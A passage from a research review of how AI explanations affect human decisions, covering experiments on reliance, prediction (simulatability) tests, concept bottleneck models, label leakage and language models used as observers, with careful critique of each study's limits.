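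Explanations did not significantly change either result. Compared with the better of the person or the AI working alone, human-AI combinations scored −0.25 when the AI gave explanations and −0.21 when it did not. Compared with people alone, they gained 0.62 with explanations and 0.65 without. This evidence is weaker than Haag's because it compares studies that included explanations with studies that did not, and the two groups may also have used different tasks or AI systems. Still, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers focus less on explanations and more on whether the person or the AI is better at the task.

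Vaccaro and colleagues cite an experiment by Ángel Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong, in which an AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying birds. People scored 55% on the reviews alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to copy it. On the birds they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either people or the AI managed alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

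A newer synthesis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by an effect size of 0.53, and the gain was larger when the AI gave an explanation. This result doesn't isolate the effect of the explanation, because the baseline is people working without AI. It also comes from comparing different studies, and the researchers tested many factors like this one without correcting for the number of tests. They treat these findings as ideas for controlled experiments.

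### How gains and losses cancel out

Explanations can change many decisions and still have a small average effect. Bansal and colleagues showed how in an experiment they designed to give explanations a better chance of helping. In the earlier studies they reviewed, the AI was more accurate than the people, so participants could improve just by following it. Bansal and colleagues instead chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate.

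In one study, 1,626 crowd workers each did one of three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, or answering logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the 50 reviews in each set and on 65% of the 20 LSAT questions. In pilot studies, people working alone had scored 87% on beer reviews, 85% on book reviews and 67% on the LSAT.

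For each task, one group worked alone and another saw the AI's answer with its confidence. Further groups also saw an explanation in one of three formats:

- reasons for the AI's answer only
- reasons for its two most likely answers
- an adaptive display, which gave reasons for the second answer only when the AI's confidence was low

For the reviews, the explanations were highlighted words selected by LIME. One extra group saw the adaptive display with phrases picked by a researcher. Participants learned after each question whether they had been right. They earned a bonus for scoring above 90% on the reviews, a score they could not reach by copying the AI.

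On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence. When they also saw highlighted reasons for the answer, they scored 88%. On all three tasks, every group that received advice did better than either people or the AI alone, but no form of explanation significantly improved scores over showing just the answer and confidence.

Reasons for the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right but, on the beer reviews and the LSAT, less accurate when it was wrong. The reasons made people more willing to accept the advice whether or not it was correct. The AI was right on 42 beer reviews and wrong on eight, so in the total, a one-point gain in accuracy on the 42 would cancel a loss of about five points on the eight.

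Book reviews were an exception, with explanations raising accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot these errors without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing them taught participants to rely on the AI less, though other differences between the tasks could also be responsible.

The adaptive display made people agree with the AI less often when its confidence was low. Their overall accuracy did not improve, perhaps because they still had to find the right answer themselves when they doubted the AI's, and also had to catch the mistakes it made with high confidence. The phrases picked by a researcher did not improve accuracy either, although people liked them more. On the beer reviews, 53% of participants rated these explanations useful, compared with 38% for the AI's own highlights in the same display.

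Two features of the experiment limit what it can show about explanations in general. First, its baseline included a confidence score, which already gives people a reason to doubt some answers. An explanation might add more for people who see only the answer. Second, the LSAT explanations could not convey the AI's reasons. The researchers found no automated method that produced reasonable explanations, so they adapted explanations of the correct answers from a preparation book and wrote arguments for the wrong answers themselves. That part of the experiment tested whether a plausible argument helps people decide, but not whether an explanation can convey the AI's reasons.

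### What an average near zero can hide

Some explanations may help considerably in one setting and do harm in another. From a small sample, Schemmer and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the true effect in a new study could lie between −0.59 and 0.74 compared with advice alone. Haag cites an experiment on medical images in which explanations of why the AI gave its answer were associated with less mental effort and better performance than more complicated kinds. In another, on investment decisions, similar explanations changed how people weighed the information and sometimes made their decisions worse.

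Haag plausibly suggests that an explanation helps when its form suits the task, but the meta-analysis did not measure how well explanations matched tasks. It also did not sort studies by whether people could use the explanation to verify the AI's answer, which Fok and Weld think is decisive.

Differences between people are harder to detect than differences between studies. If an explanation raised accuracy by five points for half the participants and lowered it by five for the rest, the study would report no average effect. A hundred studies like it would have similar results, so I² would be low. Haag could not test whether people's knowledge of AI or trust in it made a difference, because most studies did not report suitable measures.

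The small average gain of 0.09 could also come entirely from people accepting more advice from an AI that is more accurate than they are. Haag measured the accuracy of people's decisions, and too few studies provided the data to test whether the AI's accuracy affected the results. The gain is therefore not evidence that explanations help people tell good advice from bad.

Much of this evidence also comes from older AI systems and brief online tasks. Bansal and colleagues' LSAT model got about a third of the questions wrong and could not explain its answers. Their participants spent about 17 seconds on each review and 13 minutes on the whole experiment. Someone who works with the same system for months has more time to learn where it fails, but may also stop reading its explanations. Medical trials in 2026 tested language models with doctors, whose expertise and responsibilities differ from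 those of crowd workers.

Accuracy on classification tasks is only part of what explanations might affect. Haag excluded tasks in which people estimate a quantity, and studies that showed explanations afterwards to help people learn for the next case. Explanations may also save time. Among participants in Bansal and colleagues' experiment who mentioned using the highlights, 27% of those judging beer reviews and 32% of those judging book reviews said the highlights helped them read faster. If they made equally good decisions in less time, the benefit would not appear in an analysis of accuracy.

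## Experiments that measured both understanding and reliance

When explanations fail to improve decisions, people may have misunderstood the AI, or they may have understood it and still been unable to tell its good advice from its bad. Researchers cannot distinguish these possibilities from the average effect on accuracy, so they have to test understanding as well as record decisions. Casolin and colleagues did both with the 274 people in their bird experiment.

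### Two tests of the same people

The participants were 95 crowd workers, 133 psychology students and 46 other people from the researchers' university. Casolin and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of four groups for the whole experiment. One group saw only the AI's label for each photograph. The other three groups also saw an explanation, which was feature-based (the coloured overlay), example-based (two similar training photographs) or combined (the overlay on the two training photographs).

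For each of 12 photographs in Part 1, participants named the bird with the help of a reference picture for every species, saw the AI's label, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right on seven of the 12 (58%), about as often as participants were on their own, so copying it every time would not have improved their accuracy on average. The researchers told participants only that the AI was about as accurate as an average person, and gave no feedback until the end.

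The table shows the results, including how often people switched to correct advice after a wrong first answer (RAIR) and how often they kept a correct first answer despite wrong advice (RSR).

| Group | First answers correct | Final answers correct | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 59.7% | 66.9% | 41.1% | 88.8% |
| Feature-based | 61.4% | 65.5% | 33.1% | 83.7% |
| Example-based | 58.1% | 65.4% | 49.0% | 79.3% |
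| Combined | 57.8% | 63.4% | 50.4% | 72.7% |

All four groups ended up more accurate than they had started and more accurate than the AI. The group without explanations had the highest final accuracy, and none of the explanations measurably improved reliance compared with the label alone.

The kind of explanation did affect which advice people took. The two groups that saw examples kept their right answers less often than the label-only group did, by about 13 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 24.6). They also corrected more of their wrong answers than the feature-based group did, by about 17 points (99% interval 0.3 to 32.9). When Casolin and colleagues divided participants by skill, these differences appeared only among people whose unaided accuracy was at least as high as the AI's.

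People with examples seem to have become more accepting of advice but not more discerning. The label-only group corrected 41% of their wrong answers when the advice was right and gave up 11% of their right answers when it was wrong, a gap of 30 percentage points. The gap was 28 points with examples, 23 with the combined explanation and 17 with the overlay. Casolin and colleagues did not test these gaps statistically.

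In Part 2, participants saw four new photographs with the explanations but without the AI's labels, and had to say which species the AI had suggested. The AI was right about two of the birds and wrong about two. In each pair, one photograph had a high-quality explanation, in which both example photographs showed the species the AI had suggested. The other had a low-quality explanation, in which only one example did.

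When the AI was wrong and the explanation was high-quality, people who saw examples were 33.6 points better at identifying the AI's answer than people who saw only the overlay (95% interval 12.6 to 54.6). If the AI mistakes a song sparrow for a Lincoln's sparrow, for example, two photographs of Lincoln's sparrows indicate the AI's answer and also look unlike the bird in question. Casolin and colleagues noticed that examples helped only when they looked clearly different from the original picture.

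Examples did not make the AI easier to predict in general. When the AI was right but the explanation was low-quality, people who saw examples were 29.1 points worse at identifying the AI's answer than people who saw the overlay (interval 5.2 to 53.0). One of their two examples showed the wrong species, which could easily have misled them.

### Whether understanding failed to help

Casolin and colleagues conclude that greater interpretability does not necessarily make people and AI work better together. Ten of the 12 photographs in Part 1 had high-quality explanations. People with examples accepted correct advice more often than people with the overlay, but did not resist wrong advice more often. If being able to identify the AI's answer improved reliance, they should have done both.

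They also conclude that participants who could work out what the AI had predicted may not have known why, which weakens this argument. If Part 2 tested only whether people could recognise the AI's label, the experiment cannot show that understanding the AI's reasons failed to help. Recognising the label was also little help in Part 1, where participants could already see the label and needed to know whether it was right. Two photographs of Lincoln's sparrows might even make a wrong label more convincing to someone who cannot tell the species apart. Expertise may not prevent this, since Casolin and colleagues cite an earlier bird study in which experts were more easily misled by examples that matched the AI's wrong label.

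*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that people can predict an AI's answers without being able to give its reasons. In the experiment, 200 people predicted how a simulated AI would sort line charts into two classes. The AI's rule depended on local peaks and troughs, and a highlight was meant to mark the part of the chart it had used. After 20 practice charts with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answers on 20 more. In the group whose highlights were always in the right place, 23 of 51 people predicted at least 16 answers correctly. When asked what pattern the AI used, 12 of those 23 named it, nine named a wrong one and two gave none. Baer and colleagues point out that some of the other 11 may have learned the rule without being able to put it into words. The experiment supports the doubt about Part 2, but it did not measure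 reliance, so it doesn't show how people who knew the rule would have treated the AI's advice.

The two halves of the bird result also use different baselines. Examples made a wrong answer easier to identify than the overlay did, but they made people less likely to keep their own right answers than the label alone did. Compared with the overlay, examples clearly increased the acceptance of right advice, while the fall in self-reliance was not statistically significant. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that explanations can help people predict a wrong AI without helping them rely on it appropriately.

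The prediction test also used only one photograph for each combination of a right or wrong AI and a high- or low-quality explanation. The 33.6-point difference therefore comes from one bird, and its confidence interval does not account for how the result might differ with another. Part 1 used different photographs, so no participant's prediction and decision can be compared for the same bird. The analysis was exploratory, with no hypotheses fixed in advance, and the researchers reported some differences with 99% intervals and others with 95% or 90% intervals.

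Casolin and colleagues did not test whether the individuals who predicted the AI best also relied on it best. They compared groups, and a pattern across groups may not hold for individuals within them. Four questions were also too few to measure one person's ability. Someone who could identify the AI's answer 80% of the time would get at least two of four wrong about 18% of the time. A better test would give each person many prediction questions, ask for their decisions on similar cases, and check whether the two scores are correlated.

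The experiment used only one method for each style of explanation, and the details of the method may matter a great deal. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) found almost the opposite pattern in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, in which 26 people thought aloud while predicting incomes and classifying biographies. Example-based explanations reduced overreliance and helped people do better than either they or the AI did alone, while feature-based explanations increased overreliance. Each example came with the AI's prediction and the true answer, so participants could see when the AI had been wrong about a similar case. The examples in the bird experiment had no such labels. The labels may not be the only reason for the difference, because the studies also used different tasks and participants, and most people in the smaller study had considerable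 experience with machine learning.

The bird experiment assigned participants at random, so it is fair evidence that unlabelled examples can make people give up more right answers than a bare label does. It also gives researchers a reason not to treat a good score on a prediction test as a sign of good reliance. It cannot show that people understood the AI's reasons but failed to benefit from them.

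### A model with nothing hidden

In an older set of experiments, some participants could see exactly how the model calculated its answers, which avoids the problem of knowing what but not why. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 people in four experiments to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The researchers registered their main hypotheses and analyses in advance.

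In the first experiment, 1,250 people saw either no model or one of four versions of a model that priced apartments. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and its workings were either visible or hidden. The visible two-feature model was easy to follow, since it added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot to a fixed starting price. For the ten ordinary apartments in the test, every version gave the same price after rounding, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

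For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. Researchers call the accuracy of the guesses about the model *simulatability*. As expected, people who saw the two-feature model's workings guessed its predictions best. Yet they followed those predictions no more closely than other people followed those of an eight-feature model whose workings were hidden. Following them more closely would have improved their estimates, because the model's predictions were more accurate than their adjusted ones.

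The experiment included two unusual apartments to test whether people could correct a large mistake by the model. One, which was invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high because it did not account for that odd combination. People who could see the model's workings stayed closer to its inflated price than people who could not. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, had the same result.

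Seeing the formula may have distracted people from the apartment. It may also have anchored them on a high price, since people who could simulate the model well had just written down its inflated figure. People who could not see the formula often assumed the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed that it would predict a lower price and had that figure in front of them when they made their own estimate.

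Two more experiments help distinguish between these explanations. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they met the model and later saw their own first estimates beside its predictions. Seeing the workings was no longer a disadvantage. In the fourth experiment, 800 people did not have to guess the model's predictions, which removed that source of anchoring, but those who saw the workings still corrected the large mistakes less. A warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms helped people correct the price, and the difference between visible and hidden workings was no longer significant. This suggests that people had failed to notice what was odd about the apartment, even when they knew how the model worked.

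These results are better evidence than the bird experiment that someone can know how an AI reaches its answers and still rely on it badly. They don't show that being able to predict a model causes worse decisions. In the first two experiments, people who saw the eight-feature model's workings also corrected the mistake less, although they were the worst at predicting the model. All the participants were laypeople using one kind of simple model, and the tests of error correction used two or three unusual apartments. People who saw the two-feature model's workings may have benefited in a way that the main measures didn't capture. In a pilot study, their estimates moved closer to the model's before they saw its prediction, perhaps because they had begun to use its formula themselves.

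### When a prediction test gives the wrong ranking

Researchers often use prediction tests because they require fewer resources than realistic decision tasks and might show which explanation to develop further. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether they are a reliable guide for that choice. The study used a simulated AI that classified photographs of meals by whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients. It was right on 18 of 24 meals. One explanation showed four plates that the AI classed as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

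In one experiment, 183 people saw each meal's true fat content and an explanation, and predicted the AI's answer. In another, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves. Eighteen had no AI, 19 saw its advice without an explanation, and 65 saw its advice with one kind of explanation for half of the meals and a second kind for the other half.

| Measure | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
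|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the AI's answer | 64% | 64% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Preferred by people predicting the AI | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred by people making decisions | 37% | 63% |

The prediction test showed no difference between the explanations, but in the decision task, people resisted the AI's errors considerably better when they saw similar plates. People preferred similar plates after the prediction test but the list of ingredients after the decision task, even though they caught fewer errors with the list. Ratings of trust reversed in the same way. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with nearly identical designs and got the same main results.

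They suspect that the reversal comes from differences in effort. Someone who has to predict the AI's answer must study the explanation, whereas someone judging a meal can ignore it and accept the advice. In the prediction experiment, people found the ingredient lists more mentally demanding than the similar plates. In a follow-up, 11 people made decisions while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the similar plates, as people in the prediction experiment had. Talking through each decision may have made them pay attention to the explanations. If so, studies that ask people to think aloud may overestimate how much explanations help in ordinary use, which is another reason for caution about the favourable results that Chen and colleagues obtained.

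The two experiments were not perfectly matched. They used different people, only the predictors saw the true fat content, and the wording of the explanations in the decision task revealed the AI's recommendation. A difference that appears in only one of two experiments is also weaker evidence than results that point in opposite directions.

Explanations as a whole did better here than in the averages across studies. People made correct decisions 74% of the time with explanations, 68% with the AI's advice alone and 46% without help. However, the test comparing 74% with 68% treated all 2,016 answers as independent, although they came from only 84 people, so it overstated the certainty of the difference. Unaided participants did slightly worse than chance on these yes-or-no questions, so they had much to gain from an AI that was right three-quarters of the time.

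### Models that show human-readable concepts

Results from newer experiments are more encouraging, though qualified. Several use *concept bottleneck models*, which first detect whether an input has features that people can name, called concepts, such as a striped chest, and then calculate the answer from those concepts alone. The concepts shown to the user are therefore a step in producing the answer, although the model doesn't show why it detected a stripe. In many versions, a user can also correct a concept and see whether the answer changes.

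*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested such models on 705 people. In one study, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent, with concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, 342 people told Savannah sparrows from Le Conte's sparrows, with concepts such as "white throat". Everyone judged ten items, eight of which the model labelled correctly. One group worked alone, and the others saw the model's label, the label with six concepts, or the label with six concepts they could change.

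| Overall accuracy | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and changeable concepts | 83% | 83% |

Neither display of concepts made people significantly more accurate overall than the label alone, which fits the small average effect of explanations in other studies. The results were more encouraging for emails the model misclassified. People who saw fixed concepts were right about these 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label. The difference was barely statistically significant, and each person saw only two such emails.

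Participants' corrections also give some evidence of understanding in individual cases. In the sparrow study, participants changed a concept 33% of the time when the model had got it wrong and 5% of the time when it had got it right. For the emails, the figures were 22% and 9%. Many participants could therefore spot specific mistakes in the model's reasoning, although they left most mistakes uncorrected.

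It is less clear whether these corrections improved decisions. In the sparrow study, people were right 88% of the time when they had changed at least one concept and 79% when they had not, but there was no such difference in the email study. About a third of those who could change the concepts never did. When Bogani and colleagues excluded these people from the sparrow analysis, the remaining users were 86% accurate, which was better than the label-only group by a barely statistically significant margin. But people who choose to use a feature may be more attentive than those who don't, and the researchers could not exclude similarly inattentive people from the label-only group. They think this self-selection probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because the same exclusion had no effect in the email study.

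Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts are more likely to help when people find the task difficult, can easily identify the concepts and actively use them. These conditions are plausible but need a direct test. The sparrow task was both less familiar than the email task and had clearer concepts, so comparing the tasks cannot show which difference mattered. The only significant gain when the advice was wrong also came from the email task, where the concepts were more open to interpretation.

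In an earlier study of the same kind of model, *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), 104 laypeople played blackjack with a model that suggested moves. Players agreed with the model 87% of the time when they adjusted a concept and 77% of the time otherwise, but those who made adjustments were not significantly more accurate than those who did not.

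Just seeing the concepts seemed to help more. With the more accurate of two models, players were 91.0% accurate when they saw concepts and 84.6% when they saw only the model's suggestions. With the less accurate model, the figures were 81.4% and 78.1%. Each group had only 13 people, and the combined result was significant only in a one-sided test, which can detect improvement but not harm. Furby and colleagues measured understanding by asking people to rate the explanations, but the ratings did not distinguish the groups well. With the more accurate model, players who saw no explanation gave an average rating of 0.74 out of 1, compared with 0.78 from players who saw concepts.

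The same researchers asked 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology to diagnose skin conditions in ten images each, using a model that was right on 70% of them. When the doctors adjusted a concept, they agreed with the model's original answer 66% of the time, compared with 82% when they did not. Furby and colleagues interpret this as a sign that adjusting concepts brought the doctors' trust closer to the model's accuracy. The doctors may also have adjusted concepts mainly when they already doubted the answer. Doctors who made adjustments were 78.6% accurate, and those who made none were 78.0% accurate.

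Participants in these concept studies were never asked to predict the model's answers, so the studies cannot show whether those who understood the model best also relied on it best. The results do suggest that what people can do with the information matters. Someone who reads "striped chest: not detected" can find the mistake by looking at the bird and seeing a stripe, while someone given two unlabelled photographs has no comparable way to find it.

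Showing an intermediate step does not help if people draw the wrong conclusion from it. In the used-car experiment of *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, some of the 240 participants saw the AI's combined advice along with two separate assessments, one based on the car's photographs and one on its specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed. When the assessments agreed, seeing them made people follow the advice more, including when it was wrong. When they disagreed, seeing them made no measurable difference. A participant could have understood both assessments and still been wrong to treat their agreement as a reason to trust the advice more.

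## How people can predict an AI's answer without knowing its reasons

A prediction test can measure understanding because, if an explanation conveys how a model works, people who have seen it should be better at predicting what the model will do next. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, point to models that add up weighted features, which people call interpretable because they can learn the rule and apply it to any new case. A prediction test also has an advantage over a questionnaire, since people may like an explanation that has taught them nothing.

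It is riskier to infer from a correct prediction that someone knows the model's reasons, because people can predict the answer in other ways. A better test can easily rule out only some of them.

### Learning from explained examples

Colin and colleagues designed a test in which people learn from explained examples and then make predictions without explanations. They recruited 1,150 crowd workers, of whom 723 passed screening. Each participant studied five images and an image classifier's answers, and most also saw a heat map of the parts that had influenced each answer. They then predicted which of two classes the classifier would choose for each of seven new images, with no heat maps. Everyone went through this cycle three times.

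Six groups each saw heat maps from a different method. One group saw no explanation, and another saw maps unrelated to the classifier, which marked the parts of an image that tend to catch the eye. This last group was a check on whether any coloured map would make people pay more attention. Each person was in only one group, so practice with one kind of explanation could not affect results for another.

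Colin and colleagues used three sets of images. The first showed wolves and huskies, with a classifier that relied on the background, as in the experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues. The second showed leaves from two plant families that laypeople cannot tell apart by shape. The third showed kit foxes and red foxes, which a standard classifier often confuses. For the two sets of animals, they chose images so that the classifier got about half of them wrong. A participant who ignored the classifier and correctly named every animal would therefore predict its answer only about 50% of the time.

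| Average accuracy in predicting the classifier | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Map unrelated to the classifier | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Best of the six methods | 82.5% | 85.0% | 60.0% |

The wolf and husky result is good evidence that heat maps can help people learn something about a classifier. People who saw the best maps predicted its answers far better than people who saw none, and they could not have done this by recognising the animals. Three of the six methods were significantly better than no explanation on this task, and three were better on the leaves task, but none helped with the foxes. SmoothGrad was the only method that helped on more than one task.

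Colin and colleagues suspect that the maps did not help with the foxes because they show where a classifier's evidence is but not what it is. A highlight on an ear does not show whether the classifier responded to the ear's pointed tip or its width. In support of this, they found methods less useful when the highlighted regions looked alike in the two classes. Methods that scored higher on a standard automated test of faithfulness were not more useful.

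### Three shortcuts to a correct prediction

One way to predict an AI's answer is to solve the task oneself and assume that the AI is right. If an AI correctly labels 90% of bird photographs, a birdwatcher who can name every bird will predict 90% of its answers without knowing anything about the AI. An explanation can also improve people's predictions without showing them how the AI reached its answer. Highlighting the breast streaks in a photograph might help a less experienced birdwatcher recognise a song sparrow and predict that label, whether or not the AI used the streaks.

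Researchers can make this shortcut less effective by including more of the AI's mistakes. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) did this in *Evaluating Explanations*, a small study of a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The model was normally right on 93.5% of reviews, but the researchers chose reviews so that it was wrong on half. Thirty crowd workers each saw 40 reviews with some words highlighted, then predicted the model's answers for 20 more without highlights. They were right 68% of the time after seeing highlights from LIME, 69% after highlights based on the model's attention weights, and 75% after highlights on random words.

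With so few people, these differences could easily be due to chance. All three groups scored above 50%, the score someone would have gotten by judging every review correctly, but the study provides no evidence that the real highlights were the reason. Workers may have misread some of the same reviews as the model, or learned from its answers alone.

People can also read the answer off the explanation, a shortcut known as label leakage. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) give the example of a question about what marathon runners might be prone to if they push themselves too hard. The choices are passing out, death and exhaustion, and the model's explanation is that people who run too hard are likely to be exhausted. Anyone who reads this explanation can tell that the model chose exhaustion, even without seeing the question.

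Explanations can also leak the answer in less obvious ways. In *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022) studied a task in which a model decides whether a statement follows from some evidence, contradicts it or does neither. Explanations of the form "A is a B" usually accompany the answer "follows", and those of the form "A is not a B" usually accompany "contradicts". An observer who noticed this could predict the answer from the word "not" without considering what A and B were.

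A third shortcut is to *match surface resemblance*. An observer shown two example photographs of Lincoln's sparrows can find the species on a chart and predict that label without knowing which markings, if any, led the AI to it. People in Casolin and colleagues' bird experiment may have identified some of the AI's wrong answers this way.

People can predict an AI's answer without an explanation by matching, because a new photograph that resembles one the AI has called a song sparrow will often get the same label. Participants in the tests by Colin and colleagues could have done this, since they could look back at the training images. But the group without explanations could look back at the same images, so matching alone cannot account for the difference between the groups. Any test of explanations therefore needs a comparison group that sees everything except the explanation.

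### Adjusting the score for leakage

Colin and colleagues removed explanations from the test phase partly to prevent leakage. Hase and colleagues kept the explanations visible and tried to correct for leakage statistically. Their observer predicts each of the AI's answers from the case alone, from the explanation alone, and from both together. They count an explanation as leaking if the observer can name the answer from it alone.

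For each item, the gain is 1 if the explanation turns a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 if it makes no difference. Hase and colleagues average the gains separately for leaking and non-leaking items, then take the midpoint of the two averages:

Leakage-adjusted simulatability = ½ × (average gain on leaking items + average gain on non-leaking items)

Giving the groups equal weight stops the larger one from dominating the score. Suppose that 80 of every 100 items leak and 20 do not, and that the observer's accuracy is as follows:

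| Items | Accuracy from the case alone | Accuracy with the explanation | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking (80%) | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.28 |
| Non-leaking (20%) | 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.05 |

- Raw gain = 0.80 × 0.28 + 0.20 × (−0.05) = 0.214
- Adjusted gain = ½ × (0.28 − 0.05) = 0.115

The adjustment nearly halves the apparent benefit, because the explanations that did not leak made predictions slightly worse.

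In practice the two scores can differ much more. Hase and colleagues used a language model, T5, as the observer and tested it on explanations from several models and from people. In judging whether one sentence follows from another, one model gave answers that the observer predicted with 93.7% accuracy when it had that model's explanations. But the adjusted gain was −15.8 percentage points, mainly because explanations that did not leak the answer tended to mislead the observer. With explanations written by people, the observer was 98.4% accurate and the adjusted gain was 4.3 points.

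Crowd workers also rated explanations of the same kind on a five-point scale. Leaking the answer was the best predictor of a high rating, while the adjusted gain had little connection with the ratings. Choosing explanations by these ratings could therefore favour those that give the answer away.

Pruthi and colleagues object that averaging the two groups does not remove the effect of leakage. The worked example supports them, since its adjusted gain is positive only because of the leaking items, which still get half the weight. If 99 of 100 explanations only stated the AI's answer, raising accuracy on those items from 0.70 to 1.00, and the last one made no difference, the adjusted gain would be 0.15 even though none of the explanations contained a reason. If the last explanation instead corrected a wrong prediction, that single item would raise the score to 0.65. If all 100 leaked, the score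 would be undefined because one group would be empty.

Sia and colleagues found a sign of the same problem in real data. They trained a model to write explanations for the evidence task, with a picture as the evidence, and then withheld some of its inputs. Explanations written from the answer alone had an adjusted gain of 0.068, compared with 0.047 for those written from the answer, the picture and the statement. The difference is small, but a sound measure should have given clearly higher scores to the explanations based on the picture and the statement as well.

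The method also sorts items imprecisely. With three possible answers, an observer who guesses at random from an empty explanation will be right a third of the time, and the method will count those explanations as leaking. It also misses some leaks. Three of the researchers acted as the observer for 600 items, and they could name the answer from the explanation alone for 87 of the 214 that T5 had classed as non-leaking.

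Hase and colleagues point out that leakage does not make an explanation bad. They estimate that explanations written by people leak about 85% of the time on commonsense questions like the one about marathon runners, and about 97% of the time on the sentence task. A good reason often points to its conclusion. An expert who read "Heavy streaks on the breast meet in a dark central spot" would know that the answer is a song sparrow, but a vaguer explanation would not be better.

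Leakage is a weakness of the test. Observers who can see the explanation while predicting the AI's answer may score well because it gives a reason that implies the answer, or only because it states the answer, and we can't tell which from the score. The simplest remedy is to remove the explanation before observers make a prediction, as Colin and colleagues did with people and Pruthi and colleagues did when they trained models as "students". An explanation that only states the answer to one case then doesn't help with the next.

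### Language models as observers

Prediction tests with people are expensive, so some researchers now use language models as the observers. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found that these models could use shortcuts too. They asked four language models to predict the answers of classifiers for six sets of texts, including film reviews, news stories and short biographies from which the classifier had to identify a person's occupation.

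The observer always received a description of the task and the names of the classes. In some conditions it also received 20 texts with the classifier's answers, general explanations of what the classifier associated with each class, explanations of individual answers, or a combination of these. It then predicted the classifier's answers for 20 new texts, which came without explanations. The researchers chose the texts so that the classifier was wrong about half of them.

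The researchers tested three kinds of explanation: rationales, concepts, and words highlighted by LIME. The concepts came from patterns in the classifier's internal activity, which the researchers described with lists of typical words.

Even without examples or explanations, the observers scored above 0.7 on several datasets. An observer that always gave the correct answer would have scored only 0.5. To reach 0.7, an observer also had to match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. It could do this without any information about the classifier if both misread the same ambiguous texts, or if some of the supposedly correct labels were wrong. Including many errors therefore makes solving the task a less effective way to predict the classifier's answers, but doesn't completely prevent observers from relying on it.

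On one set of film reviews from IMDB, the observers seemed to ignore the classifier and judge the reviews for themselves. Without examples, their predictions matched the true label more than 90% of the time but matched the classifier's answer only about half the time.

Explanations had little effect. For three of the four observers, concepts typically raised scores by one to three percentage points, and rationales made no reliable difference. For the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, explanations lowered scores. On average, observers made the same prediction under any two conditions 77% to 90% of the time, even when one condition gave them no information about the classifier.

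The quality of the explanations also seemed to matter little. One method listed "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" as words the classifier associated with dentists. Another listed only words that counted against the class, such as "Scholarship" and "Professor". Both methods had an average score of 0.712 when the task was to tell dentists, physicians and surgeons apart. Explicitly telling the observer to imitate the classifier, even where the observer disagreed, generally lowered its score.

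Poché and colleagues propose that the observers mostly solved the task from what they already knew and adjusted only slightly for the explanations. The clearest gains support this, because they came when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger, annoyance and neutral, and the observers could rely less on their own judgement. But the researchers do not claim to have proved it, and the explanations may have contained little new information.

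In an earlier version of this test, some of the same researchers tried to block the shortcut by hiding the class names. The observer saw labels such as "Class_0" and "Class_1" and had to work out what they stood for from the examples and explanations. To check whether this worked, Poché and colleagues added a baseline that only named the class. For example, the baseline associated Class_0 with "surgeon", while a real method might associate it with words like "hospital" and "clinic".

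Once the labels were hidden, this baseline beat every real method, scoring an average of 0.022 higher than the best of them and 0.138 higher than no explanation. When the class names were visible, its score differed from that of no explanation by only 0.002. The baseline contained no information about how the classifier worked. It only let the observer translate the hidden labels and then solve the task for itself, as before.

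Taking away the explanations before the test did not prevent this kind of leakage, because the observer only had to learn the translation once. Removing class names from the explanations would not be enough either, since the word "teeth" identifies the dentists just as well.

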